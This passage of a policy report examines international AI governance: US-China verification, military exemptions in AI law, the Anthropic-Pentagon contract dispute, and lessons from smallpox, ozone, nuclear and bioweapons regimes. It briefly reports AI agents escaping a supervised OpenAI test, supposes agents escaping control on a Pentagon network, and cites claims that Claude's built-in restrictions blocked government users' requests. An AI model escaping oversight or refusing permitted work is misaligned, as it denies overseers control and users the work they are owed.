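The highest estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China is more than five times the lowest, so American inspectors couldn't tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. An honest declaration would also reveal which chips had arrived illegally, so Chinese companies might fear losing their suppliers. An amnesty for chips already in China might help, though it would reward the smugglers.

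China would have equally good reasons to distrust the United States. Anthropic says it has delayed a training run, but a Chinese official couldn't independently confirm this, even with American evaluators inside the company. Admitting Chinese inspectors would be risky, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a training run is safe may also learn how to copy it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such cooperation carries risks that both sides should weigh.

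The most realistic agreement would therefore limit very large training runs at known sites. It could slow a race between the two countries' biggest developers, but it would do little about a small group with a downloaded model.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other countries have tried to agree without waiting for China and the United States. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", to use outside testing, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

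Google and Meta have at least made promises under the White House Accord. The absence of both governments is more serious, because together they have authority over all four frontier developers and most of the companies closest behind. The signatories could still become the core of a coalition like the one Trager and colleagues propose if more large markets joined and the members made access to their markets depend on safety, but the text does not commit them to anything like this.

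Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A UN framework could include the countries that the Accord and the Paris Call leave out, but Trump had rejected global regulation days earlier. Even if countries met the deadline, open-weight developers would probably have matched the best public models of November 2026 several months before it.

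## Military and intelligence programmes outside civilian rules

Any framework the UN produces will probably leave out militaries and intelligence agencies, because governments have exempted them from most AI law so far. A military developer can therefore stay uncorrected even in a country with strict civilian rules. How much this matters depends on where the military gets its models. Correcting the leading companies also corrects much of what the military uses if it buys from them, but if it trains its own models, outsiders may have no way to correct those models.

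### The exemptions in civilian law

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this exclusion.

The word "exclusively" matters because the same system can summarise reports for a hospital and for an air force. The Act's preamble deals with mixed uses in *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

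| Case | Duties under the Act | The army's own use |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells one system to hospitals and to an army | The company must comply | Exempt |
| An army adapts a system sold for civilian use | The company must comply for the civilian version | Exempt |
| A company makes a system only for an army | None | Exempt |
| An army lends its system to the police | The police must make sure it complies | Exempt |

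A company that sells an AI system to both civilian and military customers must still meet its civilian duties, but the army can use the same system without following the Act.

The EU AI Act's exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on. Two neighbouring exclusions, for scientific research and for work before release, mention both. A company that sells a model only to defence ministries might therefore still have to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A court could easily disagree, since the Act also does not affect member states' powers over national security. A ministry that trains a model for its own use hardly needs the exclusion, because those duties generally begin when somebody puts a model on the market.

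Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, doubts that the exception will change much in practice. Security agencies may lack the money and skill to develop AI without industry, and a supplier that wanted to avoid the Act would have to build them a separate system, which might not be profitable. The exception may also conflict with a 2020 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which limited such exemptions to purely governmental activity. The commercial argument is plausible for a small European agency but less so for a customer as large as the Pentagon, which can demand different terms.

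The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, treats national security and defence differently. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) does not require a state to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. It excludes national defence altogether. The European Commission (2025) describes the convention's scope in the same way. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the security clause as a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, since human rights law still binds the agencies, but it offers little protection if an agency accidentally loses control of a system.

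The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes several allowances for federal work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Companies may remove details from their published safety documents to protect national security, though they must keep the full versions for five years. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a company's AI agents escaped control on a Pentagon network and somebody died, the company would normally have 15 days to report this to the state, but a contract that forbade disclosure would take precedence.

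IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists two exceptions to New York's RAISE Act, one for universities doing academic research and one for a research consortium called Empire AI. It lists none for defence. However, a state can't regulate the Pentagon, so the lack of a defence exception mainly affects the Pentagon's suppliers.

### Rules that governments set for themselves

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main internal rule on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons before development and again before use. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains that the directive reaches suppliers through procurement terms. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities, which is a serious gap because the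 worst known AI incidents of 2026 involved hacking.

The framework accompanying President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 prohibited some uses of AI, such as removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It also told agencies to assess the risks of other high-impact uses and keep an annual inventory of them. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and directed officials to review everything done under that order. The memorandum therefore may not reflect what American agencies must do now.

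The British Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. In November 2024 it added a more detailed directive, JSP 936, which makes named senior officers responsible for the safe use of AI in their parts of the organisation. China has published much less about its internal rules. In a 2021 paper for UN weapons talks, its government called for human control of weapon systems and asked states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China's civilian rules cover services offered to the public, so a model built only for its army would fall outside them.

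Most of the people who check whether a military or intelligence programme follows its rules work for the government that runs it. American agencies have inspectors general and AI officers, and congressional committees can question officials in closed session. These checks have some independence, but a programme can pass them all by following rules that its own department wrote and can change. No military is known to have embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed for companies.

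### Where militaries get their models

The Pentagon buys AI from the leading civilian developers. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that this report counts as frontier developers. No military is publicly known to have trained its own frontier model. Vogiatzoglou cites an analyst who finds that useful AI typically starts with commercial providers and reaches military systems later.

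A military can also download a model. In a 2024 paper, researchers linked to China's army described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop them.

As long as militaries depend on leading companies' models, they benefit from some of those companies' corrections. If a company trains a model not to deceive its users, officers get the more honest model too. Other corrections may not reach them. A classified network cut off from the internet might keep running an old version after the company fixes a fault, and the company may not be able to watch for misuse there. The military could also retrain the model or give it access to weapons that the company never tested it with.

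Limits on use are even less likely to carry over, because the customer can refuse them.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws its account of the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

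OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). The contract language that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes. It bars the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control, so the limit is no stricter than the law and the Pentagon's own policy.

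The Pentagon's case is partly about reliability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. A commander has good reason to worry about a tool that may not carry out an order, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights.

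Anthropic feared that its models would be used for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones, and called the government's measures retaliation. The strongest point in its favour is that the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had acted illegally to make an example of a critic, and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that her order blocks the wider punishment, including a ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

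But in a separate case under a 2018 law on supply chain security, an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It left the president and the defense secretary to weigh the risks.

Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings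 in three major cases since 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can choose a supplier with fewer limits, so restrictions on military use work only if every leading company keeps them. If each of four companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of keeping its restrictions, the chance that all four would do so would be only 24 per cent. The real chance may be lower, since the others have seen what happened to Anthropic. A law binding the Pentagon itself would solve this problem for the United States, but companies cannot create one through their own caution.

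### A model trained in secret

A state that trains its own model in secret may be the hardest actor to correct. It has no customers to lose, and the officials who could stop the project may be the ones who ordered it. Staff who see something dangerous can't tell the public without committing a crime. Other developers won't learn from its accidents. Other governments can't press for changes to a system they don't know about. The state may also break a treaty it has signed, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

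In the July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei imagined such a model going only to China's army for drones and to its Ministry of State Security for surveillance. A secret American model could have the same hidden faults as a secret Chinese one, and Chinese officials would have as little chance to find them.

The usual reply is that a frontier model needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many specialists that other states would notice. Amodei adds that China makes too few chips to surpass American models without American hardware. Money alone is not much of an obstacle. At 2025 prices, $200 million would buy about 6,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to pass California's computation threshold in about six months, though the newest models may well take more.

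A smaller site would be easier to hide but slower. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 1,000 chips, which would need about three years to pass the same threshold. With cooling, it would use roughly 1.4 megawatts, about as much as 1,100 American homes, and a military base could probably supply that without attracting attention. If the compute needed for training keeps falling at the rate they report, then in a little over two years the same chips could reach that capability in less than four months. Training a frontier model in secret is therefore difficult, but training a model with any given level of dangerous capability in secret gets easier over time.

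Outsiders may also be able to see a large data centre without knowing what it is for. A government could train a secret model on part of a publicly known commercial site, using chips it declared for civilian work.

Specialists can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Such silence would be a weaker clue today, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. It would still be hard to conceal that several hundred experienced researchers had suddenly left their jobs, but a project that began with a stolen or downloaded model would need far fewer people.

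The argument from visibility is therefore good evidence that a state can't secretly build a long lead over everyone else, but much weaker evidence that it can't secretly run something dangerous.

### Talks on military AI

States do discuss military AI, though mostly how to use it in war and how to keep humans in charge of weapons.

| Talks or statement | Subject | China and the United States |
|---|---|---|
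| UN expert talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | Both take part |
| American-led political declaration, 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | The United States leads it, China has not joined |
| Summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Principles for military AI | Neither signed the declaration |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both agreed |
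| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Both agreed, according to Bessent |

The UN talks had a mandate to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, but they require consensus, so a single military power can block a result. At A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The other three are political commitments without inspections.

A promise to keep humans involved could prevent some disasters, especially with nuclear weapons. It would do less to prevent accidents like OpenAI's in July, when people were in charge of the test and the agents found a way out of it. The 2023 declaration comes closest to addressing such accidents, because it asks states to test their military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but each state judges for itself whether it has done so.

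## How past global regimes handled holdouts

Since the Second World War, governments have sometimes allowed foreigners to search villages for smallpox, measure stocks of nuclear material and inspect ships that fly their flags. Each of these arrangements had holdouts, which were states or producers that stayed outside the rules or broke them from within. The damage one holdout could do depended on how the harm spread, and the other participants' options for responding depended largely on what the holdout needed from them.

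### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because travellers from the last infected country could carry the disease back to all the others. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, when 31 countries or territories still had constant transmission and 10 to 15 million people a year caught the disease.

Within each country, however, success required only that enough people be immune. Suppose each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity. If more than 80 per cent of people are immune, the average patient infects fewer than one other person, and outbreaks die out. A country could therefore stop outbreaks without immunising everyone, though global success still required every country to stop them.

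Vaccination alone didn't eliminate smallpox in every country. In India, the disease persisted although most people had some immunity, partly because the population was so dense and partly because health staff often suppressed reports of cases. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, describes the method that finally eliminated it. Search workers went from house to house with a picture of a smallpox patient and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash. When they found a case, a team isolated the patient, vaccinated the household and neighbours, and tried to trace the source of the infection. This method, now called ring vaccination, stops an outbreak by protecting the people the patient is most likely to infect.

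India used more than 120,000 people for each national search. After the first one, supervisors reported that their workers had visited 90 per cent of villages, but separate teams found that they had visited fewer than half. From then on, independent checkers revisited 5 to 20 per cent of places, and workers had to search an area again if they had covered less than 85 per cent of it.

WHO couldn't compel a government to join the smallpox eradication campaign, and many governments had too little money or too few trained staff to succeed alone. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that success therefore depended on help from other countries. The benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs, yet the campaign had trouble raising money. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the WHO history, international spending came to $98 million over 13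 years, and the infected countries spent about $200 million of their own. The United States, the largest donor, now recoups its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to guard against the disease.

### The last infected country

Somalia's concealment of smallpox cases nearly undermined the eradication campaign. In late September 1976, after seven weeks without a known case anywhere, WHO was preparing to announce that smallpox was gone. Then a laboratory in Atlanta found the virus in two samples from Mogadishu. *Somalia and Djibouti*, also from the WHO history, explains that Somali officials had known of cases for months, and that WHO's own smallpox adviser in the country knew too. The officials had hoped to deal with the cases quietly because they didn't want Somalia to be seen as the last infected country just after its rival Ethiopia had got rid of the disease.

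The deception continued after the discovery. A hospital in Mogadishu reported smallpox cases from one section but not from another. The official total for 1976 was 34 cases, but the hospital's unofficial register, which outsiders did not see until 1978, listed more than 500.

WHO's headquarters already had reason to be suspicious. Somalia claimed to have found 38 imported cases since 1972, only one of which had led to further infections, a better record than any other country's. It also claimed to have detected most of them within three days of the rash appearing, when even experienced doctors have difficulty recognising smallpox. But WHO's staff were busy in Ethiopia and elsewhere, and didn't go to check.

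For months the Somali government kept foreign experts out of patients' homes and most of the country. The health minister wanted at least $2 million before a national search could begin. WHO thought this was far too much and offered $350,000. When a proper search started in March 1977, it found smallpox throughout the south. Somalia recorded 3,229 cases that year, and WHO spent $2.2 million there, up from less than $100,000 the year before.

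With the government's full support, the campaign then took only months. Anyone who reported a case received 200 shillings, about $32, and in many areas these rewards led to the discovery of two-thirds of outbreaks. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook who had spent a few minutes in a vehicle with two patients. His rash appeared on 26 October 1977. Health workers traced 91 people who had met him face to face and watched them for 18 days. They also vaccinated nearly 55,000 people in and around his town within two weeks, and nobody caught the disease from him.

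One country could have defeated the whole campaign against smallpox. Persuasion and assistance were enough because its government wanted to avoid embarrassment and get more money, and did not want the disease to survive. Those methods would have been much less useful against a government that saw an advantage in keeping the virus.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so the damage depends on the total released. The world could tolerate continued use by a small country, but not by a very large one. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate from the time that India and China alone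 would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

The protocol first dealt with holdouts by restricting trade with them. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting those CFCs to them in 1993. Members also had to list products containing CFCs that they would no longer import from non-members, and to consider a ban on goods made with CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by obeying the same limits as members and submitting data to prove it.

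OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes South Korea as perhaps the most important success of these measures. South Korea made 52 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1990, up from 36 per cent a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the protocol threatened its access to American and European customers. It joined in 1992, partly because of this threat and partly because members got more time to adapt, technical help and the prospect of money.

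China and India joined the Montreal Protocol because of the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to set up in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. China joined immediately, and India followed in 1992. Trade restrictions had not brought them in. Both could make CFCs themselves, and DeSombre notes that producers outside the protocol might have formed their own trading bloc. Donors and recipients had equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a vote needed a majority of each group, so neither could outvote the other. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million.

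These concessions helped make CFC smuggling profitable. Developing countries could keep making CFCs for years after rich countries had to stop, and the United States taxed CFCs heavily. One industry estimate from the 1990s was that up to 20 per cent of the CFCs in use had come from the black market. DeSombre expected the problem to fade as old car air conditioners wore out, and thought the treaty would have been politically impossible without the extra time for developing countries.

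### How scientists found an illegal source of CFC-11

Countries reported that they had ended CFC production by the start of 2010. The amount of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, in the air should then have fallen faster each year, but from about 2013 it fell more slowly. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions were rising and that someone was probably making the chemical again.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from the US government's atmospheric research agency, explains how researchers traced the CFC emissions. Two networks with 13 remote stations measured the global concentration, from which researchers could calculate total emissions. To find the source, they used stations in South Korea and Japan that occasionally received plumes of polluted air, and combined these measurements with wind data to work out where each plume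 had come from. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, by researchers who did this work, identifies Shandong and Hebei provinces and their surroundings as the main source.

The table gives average yearly emissions of CFC-11 in thousands of tonnes. The middle figure for the world also includes 2018.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 | 7.2 |
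| 2014–2017, during it | 70 | 15 |
| 2019, after enforcement | 52 | 5 |

CFC-11 also leaks from old foam and refrigerators, so emissions alone don't prove new production. But emissions of two related chemicals, one a raw material for CFC-11 and the other usually made alongside it, rose and fell similarly to CFC-11 emissions in eastern China. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the studies and other investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production.

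The episode ended well, though some of it remains unexplained. NOAA attributes about 60 per cent of the fall in global emissions, plus or minus 30 percentage points, to eastern China. Nobody has found the source of the rest, because large parts of the world are too far from a suitable monitoring station. The illegal production also left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in new products, mostly foam, from which it will escape for years. EIA (2025), an environmental campaign group, says the case raised legitimate questions about whether the protocol's institutions are strong enough for their current work.

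Scientists took about five years to establish that something was wrong. The delay did little harm, because the ozone layer changes slowly and the extra CFC-11 will add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine that threatens it. It also helped that the Chinese government belonged to the Montreal Protocol and had little interest in protecting the factories.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five of them to keep their weapons for now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty's other members agree not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks.

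India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and under what conditions. These controls made bombs slower and more expensive to build, but they had gaps. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan obtained centrifuge designs in Europe, and a network he ran later sold equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from some of their restrictions although it still hadn't joined the treaty, which suggests that a large, patient holdout may eventually get the benefits of membership without joining.

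North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 1992 inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, took samples which indicated that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The inspections worked, but years of negotiation and a deal that collapsed failed to stop the weapons program. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have made the country poorer without making it disarm, partly because China and Russia have been unwilling to press it to the point of collapse.

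Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors missed while visiting its declared sites. Outsiders learned how large it was only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then designed a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and test for traces of nuclear material. Most states have accepted it, but it is voluntary.

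The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes, and it had leverage because both relied on it for protection. South Africa built six bombs and gave them up when its political situation changed. Many other countries never saw much use for a bomb.

The four nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty represent a serious failure, but they haven't destroyed the treaty's value. Each additional nuclear state adds to the danger, though the threat of retaliation has so far restrained all of them. The regime can therefore count as a partial success even with several holdouts. It would be a complete failure if building a bomb were enough to detonate it.

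### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and was one of three governments that kept its official text, yet it expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

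In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they had no right to visit and couldn't prove anything. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became known abroad only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Researchers who later visited Sverdlovsk mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Their method resembled the tracing of CFC-11, but they published the result 15 years after the accident.

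The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox. A Soviet delegate had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, and its success made the virus a more effective weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. A similar problem could arise whenever nearly everyone gives up something dangerous, because a secret violator may gain more as others comply more completely.

Between 1995 and 2001, states tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a violator and might expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection is strong, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous germ and much of its equipment would look the same in a vaccine factory. But without inspections, countries have to rely on spies, defectors and accidents to learn of violations.

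It is hard to say how many holdouts the Biological Weapons Convention could survive. Nobody stopped the Soviet programme, and the world survived it because the Soviet Union never used a contagious weapon on a large scale. If a government or group released a germ that spread everywhere, that single violation could make the treaty fail.

### Banks and harbours

Money laundering and unsafe shipping pose a different problem, because the holdouts want to do business with everyone else. In both cases, a group of richer countries extended its rules far beyond its borders by controlling access to something other countries needed.

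The Financial Action Task Force, which the leading industrial countries set up in 1989, has about 40 members and writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. In recent years the black list has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force cannot fine anybody. Its lists work mainly because banks elsewhere become more cautious about customers in a listed country.

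Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that foreign capital flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6 per cent of its yearly output when the Financial Action Task Force puts it on the grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that listed countries were quicker to pass the laws the task force wanted. The pressure does change laws, but there is much less evidence that it reduces crime. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities probably seize less than 1 per cent of laundered money.

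The countries applying the pressure may also comply less well than those they criticise. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted to hide their identity. Firms in well-known tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

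Shipping had a similar problem with holdouts. A ship must obey the laws of the country whose flag it flies, so owners can register a ship wherever the rules are weakest. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off the French coast in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Inspectors hold every ship to the same international standards, even if its flag state hasn't accepted them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and ban one that keeps failing inspections. Other regions have copied the arrangement.

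Cariou, Mejia and Wolff studied Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 and found that ships had 63 per cent fewer faults after an inspection. But an owner can avoid the system by staying away from strict ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry oil for countries under sanctions, often with doubtful insurance. The buyers ask few questions, so the threat of being barred from European harbours has little effect on these ships.

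### How many holdouts each regime could tolerate

| Regime | Holdouts it could tolerate | Could others detect a breach? | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | None | Yes, once search teams could enter | Money, vaccine and experienced staff |
| Montreal Protocol | Small users, but no very large one | Yes, though it took years | Trade limits for exporters, payments for China and India |
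| Nuclear non-proliferation | A few, as long as none used its weapons | Often, but not in Iraq before 1991 | Supplier controls and pressure from protectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None that would use a highly contagious germ | Rarely | Nothing reliable, though defectors revealed the largest breach |
| Financial crime lists | Many small ones, but no major financial centre | Yes for missing laws, poorly for hidden money | Access to banks |
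| Port inspections | Many | Yes, if the ship enters a port that inspects it | Detention and bans |

The number of holdouts a regime can tolerate doesn't determine how hard it is to run. Smallpox eradication could tolerate none and succeeded, while the fight against money laundering can tolerate many and has achieved much less. It mattered more that smallpox was easy to recognise and that nearly every government wanted to get rid of it. A demand that every AI developer be corrected is therefore not hopeless just because it is universal. But people who make dangerous AI systems usually expect to gain from them, whereas countries with smallpox expected no gain from the disease.

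### Copies and detection

AI is harder to contain than most of these dangers because software is easy to copy. CFC-11 emissions fell within about a year after the Chinese government acted against illegal production, but similar action against a company that had already published a dangerous open-weight model would not stop the existing copies from working.

Smallpox also made copies of itself, but several traits made it easier to eradicate. It infected only humans, it caused a visible rash, and survivors became immune and stopped carrying the virus. A copied AI model can sit unnoticed on a disk for years and then work as well as before, which makes it more like smallpox stored in a laboratory freezer. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus killed a photographer at a British medical school that was studying it.

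Detection is also harder for AI than for CFC-11. CFC-11 mixes into air that anyone can sample, so a factory can't hide its emissions forever. A model run privately on a few chips gives off nothing comparable, and may produce no sign until it does harm.

Some of these methods could still be used for AI. The Indian searches showed that confident reports from the people doing the work can be misleading, and that a small independent sample can reveal a great deal. An auditor could similarly repeat a random 10 per cent of a developer's safety tests. Somalia paid $32 for a report of smallpox, and a scientist's defection exposed the Soviet weapons programme. Rewards and legal protection for AI company employees who report hidden dangers might be among the cheapest ways to find them, at least in countries where it is safe to come forward.

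### Speed

The CFC-11 breach lasted about six years from the first rise in emissions to the recovery. That is about ten times as long as open-weight developers seven months behind the leaders would need to match the leaders' current models. An AI regime that reacted as slowly would usually be dealing with a capability that had already spread.

To keep the Montreal Protocol up to date, two-thirds of its members can vote to tighten existing limits, and the change binds all of them six months later without each parliament having to approve it. Members used this rule to replace rich countries' promise to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s with a complete phase-out by 1996. An AI treaty could let its members lower a computing threshold in the same way. Even so, the six-month delay is about as long as the best open-weight models have recently taken to match the leading models in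 cybersecurity.

Speed matters most when someone is about to release a finished model, and less when a danger takes many chips and a long time to build, since inspectors may have months to notice it.

### Private developers and chips

Most of these regimes bind governments, which have to control their companies. This worked for CFC-11 because the Chinese government was willing to act. It would work less well for AI if a government saw its leading developer as a source of national power, and hardly at all if the developer was a secret government laboratory like those of the Soviet weapons programme.

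Port inspections suggest a way to deal with private developers in lax countries. An owner who changes a ship's flag still has to satisfy the inspectors at the next port. Large cloud companies and markets could similarly demand the same safety tests from every developer, wherever it was registered. As with banks, the companies that controlled access would do most of the enforcing. But a developer with its own chips and no need for foreign customers could ignore the tests, just as some tankers avoid strict harbours. The findings in *Global Shell Games* are also a reason to test the leading countries' own developers at least as strictly as everyone else's.

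Chip export controls resemble the nuclear suppliers' export controls, and smuggling has weakened both. Chip controls can probably delay a holdout, as the nuclear controls delayed Pakistan, but their protection doesn't last as long, because reaching a given AI capability takes fewer chips each year.

China can make its own AI chips today, much as it could make its own CFCs in 1990. Its chips are worse for now, but threats alone may encourage it to make more. Money brought China into the Montreal Protocol, but rich countries probably couldn't pay it enough to give up a leading position in AI. Access to better chips at inspected sites might be worth more to it than cash. For poorer countries, a fund like the Montreal Protocol's is more realistic. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety rules should not stop these countries from using AI to reduce poverty, and a fund could pay for testing or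 access to safer models.

The ozone treaty also had an advantage that an AI treaty may lack. Some of the main CFC manufacturers developed the substitutes, so a worldwide ban gave them new customers. DeSombre adds that there were few such chemicals and that they had limited uses. AI companies would have a similar reason to support strict rules only if they could sell safe systems that worked as well as dangerous ones.
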